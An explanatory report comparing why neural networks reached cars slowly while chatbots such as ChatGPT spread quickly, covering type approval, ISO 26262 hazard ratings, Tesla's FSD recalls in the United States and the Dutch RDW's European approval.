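# Why safety concerns slowed neural networks in cars but not in chatbots

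## The question, the terms and the possible explanations

A neural network is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Driverless taxis depend on neural networks to recognise what is on the road. Chatbots hold conversations using a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Driverless taxis took more than a decade to reach limited service in a few American cities, while ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, had a mass audience within months.

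The usual explanation is that cars can kill people, so regulators, courts and engineers held back neural networks in cars, but had less reason or less power to hold back a program that writes text. This explanation combines several mechanisms, some of which act before a product goes on sale and some only afterwards. Distinguishing them matters because people now use the driverless car as a warning, either against regulating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) or against leaving them unregulated.

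### Two histories

In 2007 several entrants completed a US defence agency's contest for driverless vehicles that could merge, park and cross intersections in traffic, and companies then rushed into the field. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. By 2022 investors had put $160 billion into autonomous transport, according to a trade-press figure in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and in August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to run driverless taxis commercially in parts of San Francisco. By September 2026 Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to state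 data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

The chatbot's history is shorter. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an older kind of chatbot, on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day, after users steered it into posting racist messages. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of July 2026 the company had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

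Part of the contrast arises because people tend to count the driverless car from its first project but ChatGPT from its launch day. Chatbots took between six and seven years after Tay to reach a mass public, while driverless cars took eleven years from their first project to offer a taxi service in a single metropolitan area. The larger difference came after launch. ChatGPT reached a billion people in under four years, and Waymo reached 14 cities in the six years after it opened in Phoenix. Whatever delayed the launch of driverless taxis may therefore not explain why they spread slowly afterward.

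Neural networks also entered ordinary cars early, though removing the driver was slow. Camera-based driver assistance, which uses neural networks to pick out lanes, vehicles and pedestrians from video, was sold in millions of cars while driverless taxis were still experiments. When InsideEVs published *Features Like Tesla FSD That ‘Promise Too Much’ Are ‘A Bad Thing’*, Tesla fitted its Autopilot system to every new car as standard and charged $8,000 for a more ambitious package called Full Self-Driving. These systems stayed on the market despite their faults. By May 2022, the US regulator had received 758 complaints that two Tesla models braked hard for no visible reason.

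### The terms

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another through connections, each with an adjustable weight. In training, a computer gives the network examples, such as street images in which people have labelled the cars, pedestrians and trees, and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. Training does not produce a readable rule for recognising a pedestrian, so an inspector has to rely largely on tests.

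Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates continuously, but the driver remains "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as defined by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a human must take over on request. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and no human has to be ready to take over. NHTSA notes that consumers cannot buy a Level 4 car and that passengers hail one instead.

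Europe uses type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle or component before anyone may sell it. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, issues no approvals, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). It can test cars afterwards and act against those that fail. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, described type approval as "verify-but-trust" and self-certification as the reverse.

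In the United States, if a safety defect turns up after a car is sold, the maker must notify owners and fix it, usually at no charge. This is called a recall, and for software the fix may be an update. In a June 2024 recall, Waymo changed its maps and code because its cars did not reliably detect and avoid poles near the road.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Carmakers mostly follow the standard ISO 26262, which requires stricter development work where a failure would be more dangerous.

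Product liability is a maker's legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. It affects makers of Level 2 and Level 4 cars differently because a Level 2 car has a responsible driver whom the maker can blame after a crash, while a Level 4 car does not.

### The proposed causes

Five causes recur in discussions of why the driverless car was late:

- Type approval may have made cars wait for a permission that ChatGPT did not need in its first markets.
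- Liability may have deterred companies that expected to pay for every crash once there was no driver to share the blame.
- Safety standards may have demanded evidence about each function's failures that a learned network cannot easily supply.
- Incidents may have been too visible. A robotaxi crash happens in the street, in front of witnesses, while a harmful chatbot conversation usually has one. In surveys by the American Automobile Association that Brookings cites, the share of people afraid of self-driving cars jumped from 55% to 68% in 2023.
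- Market incentives may have favoured the product that a company could copy to the next customer at little cost.

Another possibility, which competes with all five explanations, is that driving was simply harder to do reliably, and that driverless cars would have arrived late even in a country with no rules.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, put the argument from consequences bluntly in mid-2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cummings held that the AI in cars and in chatbots works on the same principles: one guesses the next steering input and the other the next word, and both fail unpredictably when the world departs from the training data. The difference is that a language model produces nonsense and "a self-driving car can kill you". (Families have since sued chatbot makers over deaths, so the first half of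 that contrast has aged.)

Cummings thought regulators had not slowed the use of neural networks in cars. She asked a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, counted at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to automotive AI in the years that followed, and complained that regulation "isn't happening yet". Higher stakes are a reason to want a gate, meaning a condition that a product must meet before it reaches the public, but they do not show that anyone imposed one.

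Andrew Miller, a writer on transport policy, said in November 2025 at Harvard Law School's *Lunch Event on Steering the Driverless Revolution* (2025) that "the problem is no longer technical; it's political", according to Harvard Law School. He then narrowed "political" to "legal and regulatory". Miller wants companies to certify their own cars and bear responsibility for every incident. He has a past tie to the industry, having worked for Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Waymo's parent company. His fellow speaker Mark Fagan, who studies driverless-car regulation at the Harvard Kennedy School, takes a kinder view of regulators but also saw organised opposition as the biggest obstacle. Taxi and rideshare drivers had packed a hearing on a Massachusetts bill and were collecting signatures for a ballot measure that would put a safety driver in every autonomous vehicle. Fagan thought this would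 "kill the industry" in Boston.

Such a law would clearly be a gate. But Miller was describing 2025 when he said "no longer", and Fagan said at the same event that the technology had improved vastly in a short time. Both remarks are consistent with a decade in which the cars were not good enough, followed by a period in which the law held them back more than the technology did.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer trace the legal explanation back to 2017. In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), they blame Congress for failing to pass two bills that would have created a federal framework and overridden some state rules, and they point to the more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024. They want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models so that the same thing does not happen again.

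Their argument holds only if a car was ready, or nearly ready, when Congress hesitated, and there is little evidence that one was. In July 2024, Brookings still considered the safety advantage of self-driving cars unproven. It also found that no American authority at any level required a company to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California required permits, and to get one the maker had to state that it had tested the car and reasonably judged it safe. Arizona's rules were looser. Waymo did start its public service in Arizona, which fits the idea that rules matter, but other companies did not rush to put driverless cars there.

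Writers on online forums have had the same dispute. Some think Waymo's technology was essentially finished by the early 2020s and attribute the rest of the delay to liability and regulation. Jeff Kaufman took the other side in *Why Isn't Tesla Level 3?* (2024). He imagined the easiest conditions he could, with a car in heavy traffic below 40 miles an hour, on a highway the maker has checked, in daylight, with no rain or road works. With its Drive Pilot system, Mercedes already let drivers read or watch a film in such conditions and accepted responsibility for any crash, in Germany from 2022 and in the United States from 2023. Tesla could therefore legally do the same, and since it had not, Kaufman inferred that its cars were not reliable enough.

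The comparison with Mercedes is good evidence that the law allowed a limited product, but weaker evidence about Tesla's abilities, since a company may also skip a product it thinks few customers want. InsideEVs quotes Tesla's head of vehicle development, Lars Moravy, dismissing Mercedes's Drive Pilot as "not really useful" and describing Tesla's own system as meant for any conditions.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, came to the reliability view by losing bets. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self driving car bets* (2023) he concluded that "pretty good" is a long way from "actually good enough", and further than academic benchmarks suggest. He also thought driving was an unusual job because most minutes at the wheel are easy but the driver must not fail in the rare bad one, whereas a software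 engineer can test and correct the work. If that is right, reliability would delay cars much more than a program whose answers the user can check, repeat or ignore. Christiano's revised guess was that ten of the fifty largest US cities would have a service in about two and a half years. Frazier and Thierer counted ten cities in April 2026, so the guess was not far off.

One reader of Christiano's post also pointed to a hardware limit. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger, and those models run in data centres, whereas a car's network has to run on a chip in the car. The reader roughly estimated that Tesla's 36-watt chip used well under 1% of the car's range, that a chip drawing ten times the power would use about 6%, and that another tenfold increase would cripple the car.

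Another possible explanation is economic. Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped* describes the problems as "more economic than technical". A robotaxi company has to buy, charge, clean and park a fleet, and it needs remote staff for situations its cars can't resolve. Those staff may cost as much as the drivers they replace. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. These costs could explain why driverless taxis spread city by city after launch, but they don't explain as well the slow progress before launch, when investors were supplying billions.

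### When a factor counts as a gate

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it helps to define what would count as evidence for each. A factor was a gate if the launch waited for it, and the simplest way to check is to compare dates. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until the state's utilities commission voted to allow it in August 2023, so that vote was a gate for the paid service. California withdrew Cruise's permit two months later, when Cruise's cars were already carrying passengers, so the withdrawal was an after-launch correction, like a recall, a lawsuit or a fine.

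Better evidence comes from comparing the same product under two sets of rules. If a company's customers get a system years earlier in a place that requires no approval than in one that does, the approval rule probably caused the delay, provided that differences in roads, languages and demand do not explain it. Removing a requirement is a similar test. If the product then appears within weeks, the requirement was delaying it, but if it still does not appear, there is some other obstacle.

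The reasons decision-makers gave are also evidence, though they warrant some suspicion. Tesla told buyers in 2016 that its self-driving function was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", and Kaufman found the company using the same wording in 2019. The phrase combines a technical obstacle with a legal one, and a company with unfinished software has an obvious interest in mentioning the regulator. Internal records and testimony deserve more trust than sales pages. For liability, they may be the only evidence, because a company that shelves a product for fear of a verdict leaves no court case and no date to compare.

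An approval requirement can also cause a real but short delay. In San Francisco, the commission postponed its vote at least once, and the companies had to wait months at the end of a development effort that had begun in 2009.

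## Two neural networks in one car: the pedestrian detector and the voice assistant

A car can now contain a neural network that detects pedestrians through a camera and can trigger the brakes. The same car may also have a large language model that talks with the driver. The manufacturer, the buyer and the country are often the same for both, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of safety standards, which apply strictly to braking and hardly at all to conversation. If those standards blocked deployment, the pedestrian detector should have had to wait for them, but the chatbot should not have.

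### How each network reached drivers

Camera-based pedestrian detection predates the neural networks that now do most of it. In 2010 Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies vision systems to carmakers, launched a pedestrian collision warning on the Volvo S60, according to Wikipedia. The warning was part of an automatic braking system that combined a camera with radar. Detectors at the time relied largely on visual features that engineers chose by hand, and it is unclear whether this one used a neural network.

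The evidence is firmer by early 2015, when Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip went into mass production. In a talk, the company's co-founder Amnon Shashua described how it ran convolutional networks, the type most used for images, on the chip. According to Eyes of Things' notes on the talk, *The Future of Computer Vision and Automated Driving by Prof. Amnon Shashua*, the networks recognised general objects and up to 1,000 types of traffic sign, at 36 images a second. In 2012 such networks had begun to beat older methods at recognising objects in photographs, so they took about three years to get from the laboratory into production cars.

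A supplier like Mobileye had to satisfy carmakers, which expect their suppliers to follow the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 and deliver components that meet it (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*). Some of the pressure from safety bodies favoured putting more cameras in cars. Euro NCAP, a European body that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings for buyers, had announced new test criteria to promote automatic braking and pedestrian protection. Electronic Specifier's *Autoliv Introduces New Safety Cameras* reports that the supplier Autoliv advertised a stereo camera, for delivery from 2015, as a way to meet them. Camera systems have also received European type approval. In July 2023, Mobileye announced approval across Europe for a system that reads road signs by vision alone.

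The voice assistant reached cars much faster. On 16 June 2023, less than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mercedes-Benz (2023) offered it to the owners of more than 900,000 eligible cars in the United States. Owners could join by asking the car aloud, and Mercedes sent the software over the air. *Mercedes trials ChatGPT in its vehicles to help them sound more human* (Hetzner, 2023) describes the rollout as a three-month field test. Mercedes gave assurances about data protection and its own AI principles, but none about functional safety.

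Tesla went further and installed Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in every new car from 12 July 2025 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*). xAI had apologised at length for Grok's antisemitic output a day before the software update (Engadget, *Great, Grok is in cars now too*). Owners could choose the chatbot's personality, from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged", and Tesla assured them on its *Grok* page that it issued no commands to the vehicle.

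Much of the gap between the detector's three years and the chatbot's seven months has causes other than safety standards. Mobileye had to design a chip and have it manufactured so that its networks could run inside the car, whereas ChatGPT ran in Microsoft's data centres and the car needed only a connection. OpenAI had also spent years on language models before it released ChatGPT. Even if safety standards accounted for the whole gap, they would have added a little over two years, far less than the decade that driverless taxis took.

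### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Under ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, engineers start from the function and what could go wrong with it. They list the ways in which it could malfunction, place each malfunction in a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
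- Exposure measures how common the driving situation is. It runs from E0, so rare as to be hardly credible, to E4, a situation that fills more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability measures whether the driver, or somebody else involved, can still prevent the harm. At C1 at least 99 in 100 drivers could do so, at C2 at least 90 in 100, and at C3 fewer than that. C0 means that practically anybody could.

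A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Adding the ratings gives the same result, since a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and the maker's ordinary quality management is enough.

If a fault stops the car from braking for a pedestrian on a busy town street, the collision could kill the pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on such streets, so the exposure is E4. The rating then depends on how likely the driver is to prevent the collision.

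| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic braking for a pedestrian, but an attentive driver can brake | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| The same failure, with little time for the driver to react | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| The same failure, with nobody driving | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The voice assistant recommends a restaurant that has closed | S0 | any | any | – | No ASIL |

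The ratings in the table are illustrative, and real ratings involve judgement. In this example, removing the driver raises the hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D, even though the street, the camera and the network are the same. The higher level brings stricter development work. At ASIL C, for example, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully when something fails, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent backup running in parallel.

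The driver also changes how engineers can tune the detector. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes an example used in workshops with the Swedish car industry, a camera that looks for animals. If the camera misses an animal, the car may hit it. If it reports one that isn't there, the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. With an attentive driver, the maker can set the system to brake only when the network is nearly certain, and rely on the driver to catch most of what it misses. Without a driver, the maker has to reduce both kinds of error at once.

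All this assumes that the driver is paying attention. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) warns that drivers become complacent when they think the assistance is more capable than it is, and lose some of the skill they need to step in. A C1 rating may then overstate the driver's ability to prevent harm. ISO 26262 does require makers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but it defines a hazard as harm from malfunctioning behaviour, and here nothing has malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO to widen the definition to include harm from the interaction between people and a car that works as designed.

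The same definition explains why the voice assistant normally gets no ASIL. A false answer about history injures nobody. A driver absorbed in a conversation with the assistant may well miss a red light, but the assistant has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not cover this danger either. Offensive output is not a physical injury, so it does not count.

The exemption depends on what the chatbot is connected to. By July 2026 Grok could set destinations, make calls, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026), all of which carry little risk. Tesla is also developing a way for drivers to direct its Full Self-Driving system through Grok, with requests such as turning left at the next stop sign, as IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported that month. The language model may still need no ASIL if the driving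 software can refuse an unsafe turn. But if the software carries out every request, a misheard sentence could cause a crash, and engineers would have to rate the language model as part of the steering.

### Why learned software fits the standard badly

ISO 26262 follows the V model. Engineers work down the left side of the V by writing a specification, then refining it into a design and then into code. They work up the right side by testing each stage against the matching description. An auditor can then trace a hazard to a requirement, the requirement to a piece of code, and the code to a test it has passed.

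An engineer can specify brake pressure completely by writing down how much pressure the brakes must reach and how quickly. Nobody can define a pedestrian's appearance as completely, because people push prams, carry umbrellas, crouch and wear costumes. Salay and colleagues suggest that a partial specification might include the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. That rule can filter out some false detections, but it does not distinguish a person from a postbox. In practice, training images replace the specification. They are always incomplete, and rare, dangerous cases are the most likely to be missing.

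The design is also hard to review, because assessors can't read a network's weights and ask what each one is for, as they can with lines of ordinary code. Even retraining on the same images can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, so an assessor who has approved one version can't assume that the approval carries over to the next.

Test coverage also fails for neural networks, though less obviously. In conventional software, coverage is the share of the code's statements or branches that the tests have run. If no test reaches the branch that handles wet roads, the coverage figure shows that some code is untested. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty street may give full coverage without showing whether the network can detect children at dusk.

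Networks also make errors routinely. At 36 images a second, a detector that judged 99.9% of images correctly would still be wrong about once every 28 seconds. Engineers reduce the effect by combining many images, since a real pedestrian appears in many in a row, but successive images are similar, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. By comparison, the ISO 26262 target for random hardware faults at ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation.

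Salay and colleagues tried to measure how poorly the standard fits neural networks. They went through its ten parts and picked out every place where a learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one. They found five problem areas: new kinds of hazard, new kinds of fault, incomplete training sets, networks that replace a whole system instead of one component, and the software techniques that the standard prescribes. Of the 75 techniques it lists, 34 apply to individual software units. The researchers sorted these 34 into those that work on a network unchanged, those that would work after adaptation, and those that make no sense for a network.

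About 40% of the standard's techniques made no sense for a neural network. For example, the rule against using the same variable name twice has no counterpart in a network. Reading through the code with colleagues would need adaptation. Deliberately injecting faults works unchanged, since an engineer can break connections or alter weights and watch what happens. In the same line of work, Radlak and colleagues were less pessimistic, reporting that engineers could use or adapt 70% of the unit-level techniques that the standard highly recommends. But Salay and colleagues found that most of the highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged belonged to the lower ASILs, so the techniques fit worst for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

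They proposed letting carmakers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian, because learned software may be the only practical way to do them. Safety rules would drop the demand for a complete specification in these cases and require other protection, such as two recognisers trained on different data, whose disagreement would signal a possible error. But they advised against end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it leaves no separate components to inspect.

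Borg and colleagues ran a project with Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo that combined six workshops, a literature review, and a summer 2017 survey of 49 practitioners. At the end of the workshops, participants still did not know whether to class a neural network as a software unit or as a larger component, what complete test coverage meant for one, or which measure of accuracy to put in a requirement. They also wondered whether they could treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, which would have given them a numerical target.

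In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for a future in which such work is common. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. Only 20 respondents worked mainly on cars, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is decent evidence that safety engineers were confused at the time, but it does not show that any of them had stopped a product. Twenty-nine also expected machine learning to be important in their organisations' safety-critical work. Borg and colleagues thought that the industry would probably need new standards and that amending ISO 26262 would not be enough.

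### What the later standards added

A later standard, ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a network may miss a pedestrian against low sun because it never learned that case, even though the camera works perfectly. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, improve the system or restrict its use, and then test for dangerous situations they had not thought of. They must also consider how drivers might misuse the system, which covers some of what Salay and colleagues had found missing. The preliminary version covered only driver assistance, while the full standard extends to higher levels of automation. The maker still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

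UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL released in April 2020, is meant for vehicles without a human driver. It lists the topics that a safety case must cover. Radlak and colleagues note that it prescribes no technology and sets no required performance level. A company that follows it must therefore still make its own argument that the car is safe enough. An independent assessor can check whether that argument is complete and well supported, but the standard sets no maximum number of missed pedestrians to check against.

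ISO/PAS 8800, from late 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. This one provides requirements and guidelines for AI systems throughout their development. But it does not define how a learned component should reach a given ASIL, according to CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025). CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, had some reason to stress this gap because it was promoting its own solution, but the Swedish engineers had encountered the same gap seven years earlier.

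CARIAD's staff proposed adding three phases to the development process, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. At the end of each phase, the team tests for properties such as robustness. The more effective the test methods, the higher the ASIL the team can claim for the component. Volkswagen's development teams were already using the method when CARIAD described it in February 2025.

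Some questions probably remain open in 2026, since ISO revises its standards slowly and took seven years to publish a second edition of ISO 26262. None of these documents gives a general error rate at which a pedestrian detector becomes acceptable, or says how much test data is enough. Such a number may be hard to produce. In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) consider it impractical to calculate the safety risk of a network with many layers, and prefer to count its false alarms and missed detections. These counts are easy to compare between systems, but they describe only the situations in the test set.

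### Whether any launch waited for a standard

The dates suggest that carmakers did not need a suitable standard before they could sell cars with neural networks. Mobileye's networks were in mass production in 2015, two years before Salay and colleagues published their analysis and about nine years before ISO produced a document on AI in cars. If carmakers had waited for a standard that suited learned software, they could not have sold these systems until the end of 2024, and according to CARIAD, they would still lack an agreed way to reach an ASIL.

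The standards also have limited legal force. American law does not require a carmaker to follow ISO 26262. NHTSA has applied the first phase of the standard to a generic lane-centring system, but only as research into possible safety requirements. Commercial pressure is stronger, since a supplier that ignores ISO 26262 may lose its customers. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends, comes closest to a prohibition. Radlak and colleagues point out that it explicitly recommends against using AI in safety functions. However, carmakers work to ISO 26262, which offers no specific guidance on machine learning and leaves them room to argue for using it.

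They used that room in two ways. The first was to surround the network with other checks. The 2010 Volvo system combined its camera with radar, and Mobileye (2020) presented a design in which six different engines detected objects and confirmed one another's results. Engineers have also proposed a "safety cage", a simple conventional program that monitors the network's inputs and takes over when they look unlike anything in the training data. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent parts of a system. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal that uses this rule to apply the strict ASIL to the simple cage and only ordinary quality management to the complicated driving function.

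A safety cage around the pedestrian detector can veto a braking command when the radar shows an empty road, or slow the car when the camera image is too unusual. It is much less useful when the scene looks ordinary and the network confidently misses a pedestrian.

In driver assistance, makers relied on the driver, who remained responsible for the car, to respond to many of the pedestrians the network missed. This kept the controllability rating favourable and the ASIL lower, so the standard made it easier to sell a network as a driver's aid than as a replacement for the driver. Driver assistance did reach the market first, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't prove that the standard was the reason. Even without a standard, driver assistance would have come first if networks missed too many pedestrians to drive alone.

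There is no documented case of any launch described above waiting for a standard, but such a delay would be as hard to see from outside as a product shelved for fear of a lawsuit. Volkswagen's engineers, however, say their in-house method provides objective criteria for release, which suggests that safety-integrity work has some influence on when a feature is ready. They also expect the method to reduce the time they spend testing in vehicles.

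The standards also appear to have allowed many flawed systems through. Mirzarazi and colleagues write that, in their experience, many AI systems that looked sound in theory showed serious safety flaws after companies had deployed them in driver assistance. The standards clearly gave the pedestrian detector's makers more work than the voice assistant's makers had, and probably made the detector safer. But the makers of driver assistance never had to meet the stricter requirements of ASIL D, which would have applied if there were no driver to fall back on.

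## Tesla's driver assistance in the United States and in Europe

Functional-safety standards let carmakers judge when a network was ready to sell, but type approval gives that judgement to an authority. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a good case for measuring the effect of type approval, because Tesla offered a similar product under American and European law. FSD works on motorways and city streets, but it is a Level 2 system, so a driver must watch the road throughout.

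American customers have had FSD since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW was the first in Europe to allow it for ordinary owners, on 10 April 2026, almost five and a half years later.

### The American launch and the recalls that followed

Tesla needed no permission to release FSD in the United States. It sent an early version to a small group of customers in October 2020 and opened FSD to every North American owner who had paid for it in November 2022. Under self-certification, Tesla vouched only that its cars met the federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None of them sets a performance requirement for software that steers, so Tesla did not certify how well FSD drove.

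The two systems differ in who certifies a car and in which driving functions they permit. A maker can sell a function in the United States if no rule forbids it, but in Europe it needs a rule that allows the function or an exemption.

Once the cars are on sale, NHTSA gathers complaints and crash reports and may open a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it does more testing and demands more data. It can then press the maker to recall the cars, and most makers agree before the agency orders them to. Between 2021 and 2023 Tesla filed four recalls of Autopilot and FSD and carried them all out by software update. The numbers below come from Tesla's filings with NHTSA.

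| Recall filed | Cars | Problem | Function in customers' cars since |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | about 11,700 | An FSD update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking | October 2021 |
| January 2022 | about 54,000 | FSD rolled slowly through some stop signs | October 2020 |
| February 2023 | about 363,000 | FSD could drive straight on from a turning lane, pass stop signs without fully stopping, or respond poorly to speed limits | October 2020 |
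| December 2023 | about 2.03 million | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | October 2015 |

Faults stayed on the road for anywhere from about a day to eight years. Tesla withdrew the faulty October 2021 update within about a day. The rolling stops lasted 15 months; Tesla had deliberately programmed the car to pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no traffic. Autopilot's weak checks on drivers lasted eight years. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and took 28 months to get a recall, which Tesla still considered unnecessary.

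NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened another to find out whether Tesla's update had worked.

NHTSA also has two open investigations into FSD. The first began in October 2024 and examines how FSD copes with glare, fog and dust, in about 2.4 million cars. The second began a year later and concerns FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic laws, in about 2.9 million cars. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation in Brussels, notes that NHTSA had escalated the visibility case by April 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order a recall, opened an inquiry in June 2026 after a Tesla that was reportedly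 driving itself hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. Courts are a further check. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash.

FSD stayed on the American market while it was under investigation, because an investigation does not suspend sales. The recalls also reflect its growth, covering fewer than 12,000 cars in 2021 and 363,000 in early 2023.

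### The European route

European countries take most of their technical rules for cars from a United Nations forum in Geneva. For years the main obstacle to a system like FSD was UN Regulation 79, on steering. It allowed a car to hold its lane, or to change lanes when the driver ordered it, within limits on how sharply the car could turn. It had no category for a car that turns left at a junction without the driver ordering it. In 2019 Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe to stay within the limits on turning.

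UN Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's name for Level 2 systems that handle steering and speed together, and it allows them to do more than Regulation 79 did. FSD still did not fit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, lists three departures from the existing rules:

- Drivers must normally keep their hands on the wheel, with an exception for some motorway systems. FSD lets them take their hands off on other roads too.
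- FSD may match its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit.
- The rules assume that a car has separate functions, each of which an authority can assess. FSD is an end-to-end system that works as a single whole.

The last item is the kind of design that Salay and colleagues had advised against in 2017.

RDW therefore turned to Article 39 of the EU's regulation on vehicle approval, which covers new technology that is incompatible with existing requirements. The procedure has five steps.

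1. The maker applies to a national authority of its choice. It must show that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as the current requirements.
2. If the authority is satisfied, it grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise this approval at once, or wait.
4. The European Commission drafts a decision for the whole EU, and the member states vote on it in a committee, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The draft passes if at least 15 of the 27 states support it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population.
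5. If the vote succeeds, the maker can offer the system throughout the EU, and the Commission must start adapting the rules so that every maker can use the technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years. If the vote fails, the national approvals expire after six months, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

RDW points out that Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways, and that BMW has approval for hands-free motorway driving with automated lane changes. Tesla's application differed because it extended hands-free driving to towns and country roads.

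### RDW's assessment

RDW and Tesla tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment, in over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with FSD had driven in Europe. Tesla's work covered 4,500 tests on closed tracks, 13,000 ride-along evaluations and more than 400 separate requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

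To judge whether FSD was safe enough, RDW compared data from test cars that had FSD with data from the newest Tesla models that met European safety rules but didn't have FSD. Its own data experts checked Tesla's statistics. Comparing FSD cars with similar Teslas is better than comparing them with the average car on the road, which is older, has weaker brakes and lacks the latest crash-avoidance systems. When the cars are similar, more of any difference is likely to come from FSD.

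The tests could show how well FSD drove, but they were less suited to showing how well customers would supervise it. Before April 2026 no ordinary European owner could use FSD, so the people supervising it were presumably testers who knew that it might fail at any moment. A commuter who has used it for six months without trouble may pay much less attention.

The case for approval relies on the driver's supervision. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, called monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". The driver is the backup, as with the pedestrian detector. Cameras watch the driver's eyes and check that the driver's hands are free to take the wheel. FSD warns an inattentive driver and, if the warnings don't work, temporarily locks the driver out.

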